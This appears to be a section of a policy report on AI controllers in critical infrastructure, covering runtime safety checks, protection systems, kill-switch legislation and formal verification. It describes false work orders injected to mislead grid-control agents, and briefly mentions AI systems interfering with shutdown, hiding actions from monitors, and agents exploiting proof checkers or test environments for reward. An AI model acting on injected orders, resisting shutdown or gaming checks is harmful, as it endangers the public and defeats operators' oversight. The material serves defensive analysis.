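The United States is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command start operating by 1 October 2027.

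The command does not exist yet. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it, but that some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

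Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Army leaders want autonomous combat vehicles and "fires", meaning artillery, rockets and missiles, in service no later than fiscal 2028. The Army's order does not specify how much each weapon may do without approval. In Ukraine, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times, but that figure includes drones that people fly remotely, so it does not show how many casualties autonomous weapons cause.

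American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for every attack. As the former official explains in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's directive requires some autonomous weapons to pass two extra reviews by senior leaders, one before development and one before use. The second review can catch known flaws, but an enemy may find new ones during the war.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. They gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it will be legally binding. The Army's deadline for its autonomous artillery and combat vehicles is the end of September 2028, about two months before that text is due.

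## Can independent safeguards contain a faulty or hijacked controller?

A controller can do only what its permissions and equipment allow, whatever causes it to misbehave. The town's float switch cuts power to the pump whether a bug, an intruder, a false work order or a badly chosen score kept the motor running. Engineers who limit the equipment therefore don't have to predict what will go wrong with the controller.

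Independent safeguards have gaps, since a float switch that stops a pump can't start an idle one. A safeguard also can't contain a controller that can change it, so a switch wired to the motor is safer than a maximum level stored in a file the controller can edit.

A runtime check is a separate program that tests each action the controller proposes against fixed limits before equipment carries it out. A protection system acts later, once the process has passed a limit. If both fail, or if they shut down something people need, staff may have to run the equipment by hand.

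### A check between the AI and the grid

A runtime check could catch a command that a false work order tricked a language-model agent into sending. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, proposes one for power grids. The agent has no password for the grid's equipment and can only propose actions, which go through these steps:

1. The agent chooses one action from a short list: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the demand at one place, or do nothing.
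2. The check confirms that the command names real equipment and uses permitted numbers.
3. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates how the electricity would flow.
4. It compares the result with fixed limits. The grid must stay in one piece, no line or generator may exceed its rating, and cuts in demand must stay within set budgets.
5. If the command passes, the check releases it to the control system. If not, the grid stays as it is, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

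The calculation in the third step is a simplified one that engineers call DC power flow. For a line between junctions *i* and *j*,

flow = *b* × (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)

Here *θ* is the voltage angle at each junction, or how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the others, and *b* is a measure of how readily the line carries power. The software finds the angles at which the power entering each junction equals the power leaving it, then uses them to calculate the flow on each line. On Rafy's small test grid, the whole check typically took 0.18 milliseconds.

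Suppose three identical lines carry 180 megawatts into a city, 60 on each, and each can safely carry 100. A false note leads the agent to propose disconnecting one line. The check predicts 90 megawatts on each of the other two and allows the command. If the agent then proposes disconnecting a second line, the check predicts 180 megawatts on the last one and blocks the command. The check can do this without detecting the note or identifying it as an attack.

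The first command was still harmful because the city would now lose power if either remaining line failed. Rafy's check tests the state of the grid right after a command, but not whether the grid could survive a further failure (N-1 security). An attacker could use permitted commands to remove the safety margin, then wait for a storm to take out another line. Rafy leaves N-1 tests and multi-step attacks to future work.

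### 421 unsafe commands against none

Rafy tested the check on a simulated grid with 14 junctions, five generators and 20 lines. A random program proposed the commands, and no language model took part. In 500 trials that represented attacks, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it proposed 421 unsafe commands.

| Safeguard | Unsafe commands carried out in 500 attack trials |
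|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check of the command's format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The figure of 421 doesn't measure how easily attackers can fool a real language model, since Rafy chose the rate. The zero was also expected, because the same model of the grid determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the check refused. Any other result would have revealed a programming mistake. Rafy acknowledges both points.

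The format check stopped none of the hostile commands because all of them were well formed. The phrase filter missed attacks that used disguised wording or came from a tampered procedure. TwinGridShield checks a command's consequences, so it works the same way for accidents as for attacks. In another 500 trials that represented normal operation, it also refused 40 unsafe commands and blocked no safe ones.

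### When the checker has the wrong data

In a second experiment, Rafy made the simulated grid differ from the model the check uses. The table gives the share of unsafe commands the check then accepted.

| Size of the error | Load readings wrong by up to this much | Line ratings overstated by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

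With a 20% error in the ratings, a line rated at 100 megawatts could actually carry only 80. The ratings were all wrong in the same direction, whereas the errors in the load readings were random and partly cancelled out. An attacker would choose errors deliberately, so 5.63% probably understates the danger from falsified readings. An intruder might also edit the file of line ratings without touching the AI.

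False readings can defeat the controller and the check together because both usually rely on the same estimate of the grid's state. As the earlier example with three meters showed, an attacker who changes several readings in proportion can pass the grid's own error check. Suppose the city really uses 240 megawatts, but false readings put the total at 180:

| | According to the readings | In reality |
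|---|---|---|
| Load on each of three lines | 60 MW | 80 MW |
| Load on each of two lines after one opens | 90 MW | 120 MW |
| Safe limit for each line | 100 MW | 100 MW |

Nothing in the readings would lead the AI to avoid opening a line or the check to block it. A second check that used the same readings would not help. A single well-guarded meter on the city's total demand would help, as long as the check used it and the AI's other data sources could not overwrite its readings.

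Rafy also suggests safety margins. If the check assumed every line could carry only 80 megawatts, it would catch the commands that passed because of overstated ratings. But it would also block commands that put 90 megawatts on each of two lines whose real limit was 100. On a busy day, this could stop routine maintenance, and staff might be tempted to switch the check off.

### When refusing a command isn't enough

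TwinGridShield responds to a bad command by doing nothing and calling for help. This is suitable for a line repair, which can wait, but not for controlling a grid's frequency, where the imbalance may grow while everyone waits for a decision.

In Shamseldein's (2026) *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, a conventional automatic controller takes over instead. The AI is structured like a language model, but it reads grid measurements and proposes new settings for 48 generators ten times a second. One check predicts the power flow on each line. Another simulates the grid's frequency over the next second and rejects any action that would make it change too fast or fall below 59.4 hertz, the point at which the grid starts cutting off customers automatically. If either check rejects the proposal, the conventional controller sets the generators for that step.

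Shamseldein trained the AI for a simulated version of the grid in the north-eastern United States and nearby regions, with many wind turbines and fewer heavy spinning generators. On that version, the checks rejected 0.78% of the AI's proposals. On the original grid, they rejected 99.9%, so the conventional controller did nearly all the work. Customers would have kept their power, though the owner would have wasted money on the AI.

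The test was easy, however, because the simulation forced supply and demand to balance at every step, which kept the frequency close to 60 hertz under every controller. The second check also treats the whole grid as one large generator, so it can't detect generators in one region swinging against those in another. Shamseldein did not test corrupted readings, which could mislead the AI, the conventional controller and both checks at once.

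### Protection systems and the Triton attack

A protection system measures the process directly, so it can respond without information about the controller's commands. Suppose a hijacked controller feeds too much gas into a vessel. When the pressure reaches 40 bar, a separate sensor signals a separate computer, which closes a separate valve. Designers usually choose a valve that closes when it loses power, so a cut wire also stops the gas.

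Important systems often have three sensors and act when at least two of them agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing the danger, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more miss it is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Voting also prevents one faulty sensor from shutting down the plant for nothing. But it gives little protection against someone who can reprogram the computer that counts the votes.

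In 2017 intruders broke into the workstation that engineers used to program the protection system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The intruders installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' memory. A physical key on the controller can block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows them.

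Triton failed before it could do what its makers apparently intended. In August the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down safely. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led investigators to the malware. An earlier shutdown in June had not exposed the intruders. American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack in 2022.

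With the protection system disabled, an intruder could have pushed the plant into a dangerous state without triggering a shutdown. Nobody outside the group knows whether it planned to. Triton shows that an intruder can reach a plant's last line of defence. It also shows that a good defence can be simple, since turning the key would have blocked the new program. A mechanical relief valve is even harder to attack over a network because it has no program to rewrite.

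An AI project could weaken this separation even without an attack. A model that predicts equipment failures works better with more data, and the protection system's sensors are a good source. A connection that only sends readings out is fairly safe, but one that also lets the AI adjust alarm limits would recreate the weakness Triton exploited.

### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

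Suppose a runtime check misses 5% of dangerous commands, the protection system fails in 1% of the cases that reach it, and staff fail to prevent serious harm in 20% of those that remain. If the failures are independent, *q*, the chance that the safeguards fail, is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that in 2% of attacks, one stolen password lets the intruder disable both the check and the protection system:

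0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0041, or about 1 in 240

Serious harm is now about 41 times as likely, although the owner still has all three safeguards. Giving the protection system its own password and network would reduce the risk far more than halving the runtime check's error rate, which would make almost no difference.

Protection systems can also work as designed and still leave people without power. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout kept most of the equipment intact, but operators then had to restore the grid.

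### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had stolen staff passwords months earlier, and they used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not regain control. The attackers also destroyed the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

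Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, although the control centres were still not fully working two months later. The attack involved no AI, but a hijacked AI controller with permission to open breakers could cause the same kind of outage, and closing them by hand would still restore power.

Manual recovery worked partly because the attackers had opened the breakers without destroying the heavy equipment. A crew can close a breaker in minutes, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. The companies also had enough people who knew how to operate a substation without a computer.

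The number of crews matters as much as their skill. If ten crews each need 90 minutes to reach and restore a substation, they can restore 30 substations in four and a half hours, but 300 would take them 45 hours without a break. A single AI system that controlled several companies' breakers could therefore cause an outage that none of them had the staff to repair quickly.

### How operators lose the skill

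A more reliable AI controller may leave its operators less prepared for a failure, because they get less practice at taking over. Suppose a person has to take over once every ten years on average, and an operator stays in the job for five. The chance that the operator never has to take over is e^(−5/10), or about 61%. If the AI failed every month, almost every operator would get practice.

The US Army had a similar problem with Patriot, whose officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Swissgrid's current operators used to activate reserves by hand, but those who join now that the Optimizer has taken over may never have done it on a difficult day. The same could happen at the Japanese chemical plant when the staff who once adjusted the distillation column's valves retire.

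CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. These checks might have revealed that the alarms in Ohio had gone silent in 2003. Regular drills with the AI switched off would also preserve skills, although they cost money and risk some mistakes.

Xie finds that researchers often discuss human oversight in general terms but rarely specify when operators should intervene, how they should handle alarms or how they should undo the AI's actions.

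### What does an off switch leave running?

As Wiener pointed out, an off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended. Something else must also be able to do the controller's job once it is off. The town can use the water in its tank for a while, but a grid operator who switches off an AI that balances supply and demand needs a replacement within seconds or minutes.

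The best switch for the town would therefore disconnect the AI and return the pump to the PLC's old two-metre rule. It should also be a physical switch at the pump station, so that neither the AI nor an intruder on the network can disable it.

Lawmakers in Washington are debating a different kind of switch, one at the company that supplies the AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and cut off users, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

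The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The department could act after a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

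These thresholds leave out most of the AI that now controls physical equipment. A model that runs a distillation column or a cooling plant surely costs far less than $100 million to develop, though the department could revise the definitions each year. A supplier also can't switch off an open-weight model that a utility has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the attack began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

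An order could also come too late, as it would have in the 2003 blackout or at Knight Capital, because the department would first have to determine that an incident had already occurred and consult two other parts of the government. A company could stop its own model sooner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against an intrusion. He also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum.

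A supplier's shutdown switch could itself cause a large outage. If 100 plants relied on the same model, shutting it down would remove 100 controllers at once, just as a shared flaw could. The bill would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, along with measures such as moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But a utility can move to a backup only if it has kept one in working order.

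Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches that let people halt AI agents in an emergency. Co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). For infrastructure, Gates has the stronger case, although monitoring doesn't replace the switch. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

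### What operators are supposed to do

The most detailed official advice is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's Cyber Security Centre and their partners. The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology could do the job without AI. If owners choose AI, the agencies advise them to test it away from the working plant, keep an inventory of its components, and record its actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

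To handle AI failures, the agencies recommend setting performance and safety thresholds in advance and returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI permanent access to it, which would make it harder for an intruder to reach the equipment through the AI.

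The agencies also suggest that owners insist on contracts that let them disable AI features, and ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. They want suppliers to report signs that an AI might give bad advice or take inappropriate actions. The advice is voluntary, and a small water utility may have little power to demand such terms from a large supplier.

The American power industry is working on a common way to judge AI products before utilities use them. EPRI, a research institute that works for electricity companies, has launched SAFERai.power, an initiative with more than 25 founding members, including Duke Energy, Microsoft and NERC. T&D World reports that it will produce a framework that covers failures, guardrails and levels of autonomy, templates in which suppliers and utilities document risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit.

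Shared templates could help utilities without AI specialists. But the initiative has no power to keep an unsafe product off the grid, and many of its members sell or buy the products it will assess. NERC's involvement could eventually matter most, because NERC writes reliability standards that can become binding.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by making some duties compulsory. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, keep technical records, protect against attacks and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure category covers AI meant as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

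Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on the term "safety component". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes narrow criteria for the high-risk category. An AI that watches for dangerous pressure in a water main would probably qualify. One that schedules pumps to save money might not, even though a hijacker could use it to empty a water tank.

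An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in service by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to those meant for public authorities. A private utility that installs an AI controller in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

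## Can the flaws be removed by mathematical proof?

Safeguards limit the damage a flaw can do but leave the flaw in place. Formal verification is meant to remove it. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, and a computer checks the proof. Unlike tests, which cover only some of a program's possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them, including the rare ones that attackers look for.

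### A proof about two valves

Suppose the town's treatment works feeds two chemicals through one pipe. Valve A lets in bleach and valve B lets in acid. Mixed together they give off chlorine gas, so the program that runs the valves must never open both at once. It stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are 1 for an open valve and 0 for a closed one. Both valves start closed, and the program accepts four commands:

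| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Open A | If *b* = 0, opens valve A and sets *a* = 1. Otherwise does nothing |
| Open B | If *a* = 0, opens valve B and sets *b* = 1. Otherwise does nothing |
| Close A | Closes valve A and sets *a* = 0 |
| Close B | Closes valve B and sets *b* = 0 |

Testing every sequence of 20 commands would take 4^20 tests, or about 1.1 trillion. A proof only has to consider each of the four commands once. At the start, *a* and *b* are not both 1. Suppose that is still true just before some command. "Open A" changes *a* only if *b* is 0, and it leaves *b* at 0. "Open B" works the same way with the letters swapped. The two closing commands can only turn a 1 into a 0. So *a* and *b* are not both 1 after the command either, and the same reasoning applies to every later command.

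Proofs about real software often work this way too. They show that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. There may be thousands of steps, so a program called a proof assistant checks the reasoning line by line.

### How a proved program can still fail

Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. In the example, ψ is that the two valves are never open together. φ includes the assumptions that a valve closes when the program sends the command to close, and that the program finishes one command before it starts the next.

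If valve B sticks open, φ is false. The program has set *b* to 0, so the next "Open A" command lets bleach into a pipe that already contains acid. The other assumption fails if someone installs the program on a controller that handles two commands at once. Each command could then check the other valve before either had opened its own. This is a race condition, like the one in GE's alarm program.

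The requirement can also be wrong. The program may close valve A and open valve B a second later, while there is still bleach in the pipe. The gas then forms even though the valves are never open together. The engineer should have required a rinse in between. A program that never opened either valve would also satisfy ψ, but the town would get no disinfectant.

Russell and colleagues note that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against. An attacker can break an assumption in φ by feeding the system a false valve-position reading, or exploit an omission in ψ by sending a harmful sequence of permitted commands.

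### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel decides which programs may use which memory and devices, so a flaw in it can expose everything else on the computer. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a lower-level language. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including the kernel's design and new research tools, took about 25 person-years.

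That is about 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million-line program, about the size of the one in which GE's engineers looked for their alarm bug, would take more than 3,000 person-years.

The proof shows that the C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. Further proofs show that one program cannot change or read another's data without permission. On some processors the proof extends to the machine code, so the developers don't have to trust the compiler.

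seL4's developers report that the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The contrast is stronger evidence than the clean record alone, since all this code belongs to the same project and runs on the same machines.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what φ contains. The hardware must work as described, and nobody may have tampered with it. The assembly code and the start-up code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, in which one program works out another's secrets from how long operations take.

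### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme's largest test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of hired attackers took over the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

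The helicopter had one computer for flying and another for its mission, which included talking to the ground station and running the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They ran the existing software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This alone added no security.
2. They split the software into separate compartments with only narrow channels between them.
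3. They rewrote critical parts, including the part that handles commands from the ground station, in a language that rules out many common coding errors.

The camera's software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers had all the code and documentation and six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, but failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's compartment, and they still could not get out of it. They tried again in February 2017 during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

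DARPA's claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's compartment is a little too strong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system was informal, and its analysis of a similar quadcopter excludes radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

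A plant owner could assume that an AI controller has flaws and put it in its own compartment, like the camera. An intruder who hijacked the AI could not use it to alter the safety software on the same computer. But the AI has to send commands to do its job, and the kernel cannot detect whether a permitted command is harmful. A runtime check can, and it may be small enough to verify.

### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

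A neural network has no readable rules, but it is still a formula, so it is possible to prove limits on its output. Consider a tiny network that sets the speed of the town's pump. Its input *x* is how far the water is below the top of the tank, from 0 to 4 metres. It has two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 2)

speed = 25*h*₁ − 25*h*₂, as a percentage of the maximum

The owner wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 80%. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Since *h*₁ is at most 4 and *h*₂ is at least 0, the speed is at most 100%. That bound is true but too loose to prove the 80% limit, because it allows for *h*₁ being 4 when *h*₂ is 0, which never happens.

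An exact method checks each case. If *x* is 2 or less, *h*₂ is 0 and the speed is 25*x*, which is at most 50%. If *x* is more than 2, the speed is 25*x* − 25(*x* − 2), which is always 50%. The speed therefore never exceeds 50% for any reading between 0 and 4 metres, even one that an attacker made up.

These proofs take so much computation because there are so many cases to check. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with *n* units has up to 2^*n* combinations. With 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools rule out many combinations at once and use quick bounds where they can, but no known method avoids this growth in every case.

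Such a proof would still be valuable for a controller like the one Chung and Zhang trained, which had no voltage violations under two simulated attacks. A proof could cover every possible change of up to 10% in the readings, not just those the two attacks produced. It would also need equations for how the grid responds, which would become part of φ. If the controller kept learning, somebody would have to repeat the proof after each update.

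Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that statistical guarantees for learning systems needed prohibitively large samples even in simplified settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification for general-purpose AI as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. That definition is broad enough to include a careful argument without a mathematical proof.

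Language models are much larger than the pump network, and nobody has a suitable ψ for them, a formula like "never exceed 80%" that defines "safe" for everything a model might read and write. Even "ignore instructions from outsiders" is hard to define. When a contractor's work order says that a second breaker must be open, it may be an attack or a genuine safety warning, and the wording may not be enough to tell which. Engineers can more easily prove properties of the software around the model, such as that no command to open a breaker goes out without an operator's approval.

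### AI has made proofs much cheaper

Few companies could afford 25 person-years of work for 7,500 lines of code. AI has cut that cost, most visibly in mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines for the proof assistant Lean in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, but succeeded once they worked from a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

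AI agents can also check whole reference works. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents at the start-up Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code.

The proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to read those millions of lines or trust the AI that wrote them. Someone does have to read the theorem and confirm that it is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on a single line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but no such line defines correct behavior for a controller that runs a power grid.

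The clearest software result comes from MIT, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small kernel used to teach operating systems (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | 102 days |
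| Who wrote the proof | People | Mostly AI agents, with two researchers directing them |

The comparison is rough. The time for seL4 includes creating the kernel, and the seL4 proofs cover confidentiality, which the xv6 proofs do not. But the xv6 proofs cover the start-up code, the assembly code and direct writes to memory by devices, all of which seL4's developers had to assume were correct.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. It also exposed a mistake in φ, a bug in the formal model of the processor that the researchers had started from. People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and helped design the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

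One of their theorems covers what appears on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. The theorem would still hold if the system printed nothing, just as the valve program could satisfy ψ by never opening a valve. The researchers therefore point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. If a user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, although the kernel remains intact.

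Companies already use verified software for some narrow jobs. Lean (2026) lists a verified privacy component in an Amazon data-sharing service and continuing work on Microsoft's core cryptographic library. Amazon also runs simpler automatic proofs a billion times a day as part of the security controls for its cloud storage, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. These jobs suit verification because their requirements are precise. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that verification will stop being a burden once AI can write verified software as easily as any other kind. That seems plausible for a compression program or a cipher, but less so for a grid controller, whose requirements people would still have to agree on.

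### Flaws just outside the proof

The compression program lean-zip shows where bugs can remain. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the code, without knowing that anyone had verified it.

In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. But it crashed the program with a 156-byte file whose header gave a false size of several exabytes. Nobody had verified the part that reads headers. It also found a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

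Proof assistants have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because its compiler treated a piece of text differently from its logical rules. The exploit worked only for proofs that rely on the compiler. Lean can list what a proof relies on, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard axioms, not the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Still, an AI that earns rewards for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such a bug, as other agents have exploited their test environments. A second, independently written checker would make that harder.

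### Why old plants will benefit last

HACMS showed that engineers can add verified software to an existing machine. But Boeing's engineers knew the helicopter's design and could reorganise its software. A water utility with a 12-year-old PLC probably has neither the source code nor anyone who could rewrite it.

A proof also needs a precise model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use the official formal model adopted by the organisation behind their processor's design. The maker of an old PLC may never have written one, and may no longer support the product.

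A successful proof changes nothing in the plant until someone installs the verified software. If the proof attempt reveals a bug, the fix, like any other, has to wait for a planned outage. A PLC that a utility installs in 2026 and keeps for 15 years will still be running in 2041, however easy proofs become in the meantime.

The utility could instead put a small, verified device between the network and the old PLC. The device would pass on a command only if it came from an authorised sender and stayed within fixed limits. The HACMS mission computer similarly protected the flight computer by forwarding only authenticated commands. The device would protect the PLC only if there were no other way to reach it. In Poland, attackers reached one plant over a private mobile network.

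### Which flaws would a proof have removed?

| Flaw | Could a proof have removed it? |
|---|---|
| The pump program treats a blank reading as zero | Yes, if the specification covers missing readings |
| The race condition in GE's alarm program | Yes, if the proof covered processes that run at the same time, as the xv6 proof does |
| Old code on Knight Capital's eighth server | Only in part, since a proof about the new code does not apply to a server without it |
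| Patriot's overly broad criteria for missiles | No, because the requirement itself was wrong |
| Default passwords at Polish wind and solar farms | No, because the devices were meant to admit anyone with the password |
| Meter readings that an attacker changes in proportion | No, because φ is false |
| A false work order that misleads a language-model agent | Not in the model, but a proof about the surrounding software could limit the commands it can send |

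Proof works best against coding mistakes, the same flaws that AI models now find by the thousand. For new software with a clear specification, it could bring *N*, the number of exploitable flaws, close to zero in the parts it covers and remove much of the advantage AI has given attackers. Attackers could still exploit passwords, sensors and permitted commands.

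## Is an AI controller riskier than the people and software it replaces?

Even with proofs and safeguards, an AI controller will have some flaws, but so will the people and software that run infrastructure now. FirstEnergy's operators set aside two telephone warnings in 2003, a Patriot crew trusted a wrong label on a screen, and Polish wind farms kept their factory passwords. An owner who rejects AI for being imperfect still has all of those weaknesses. This is probably the best objection to this report's argument, because an AI controller should be compared with the operators and equipment it would replace.

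The objection is stronger when an AI replaces people than when it replaces software. An AI that takes over an operator's decisions removes that operator's tiredness and mistakes. But an AI that schedules the town's pump still sends its commands through the old PLC, so the town now has the AI's flaws in addition to the PLC's.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Nobody has blamed AI. The board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

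The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Power stations and shunt reactors (large coils) can absorb it and lower the voltage.

Shortly after noon, the grid had two bouts of oscillation. Operators calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also raised the voltage. An official panel of 49 experts reconstructed what happened next in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

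| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

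Power plants disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to connect the rest by hand, and the first large loss came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise.

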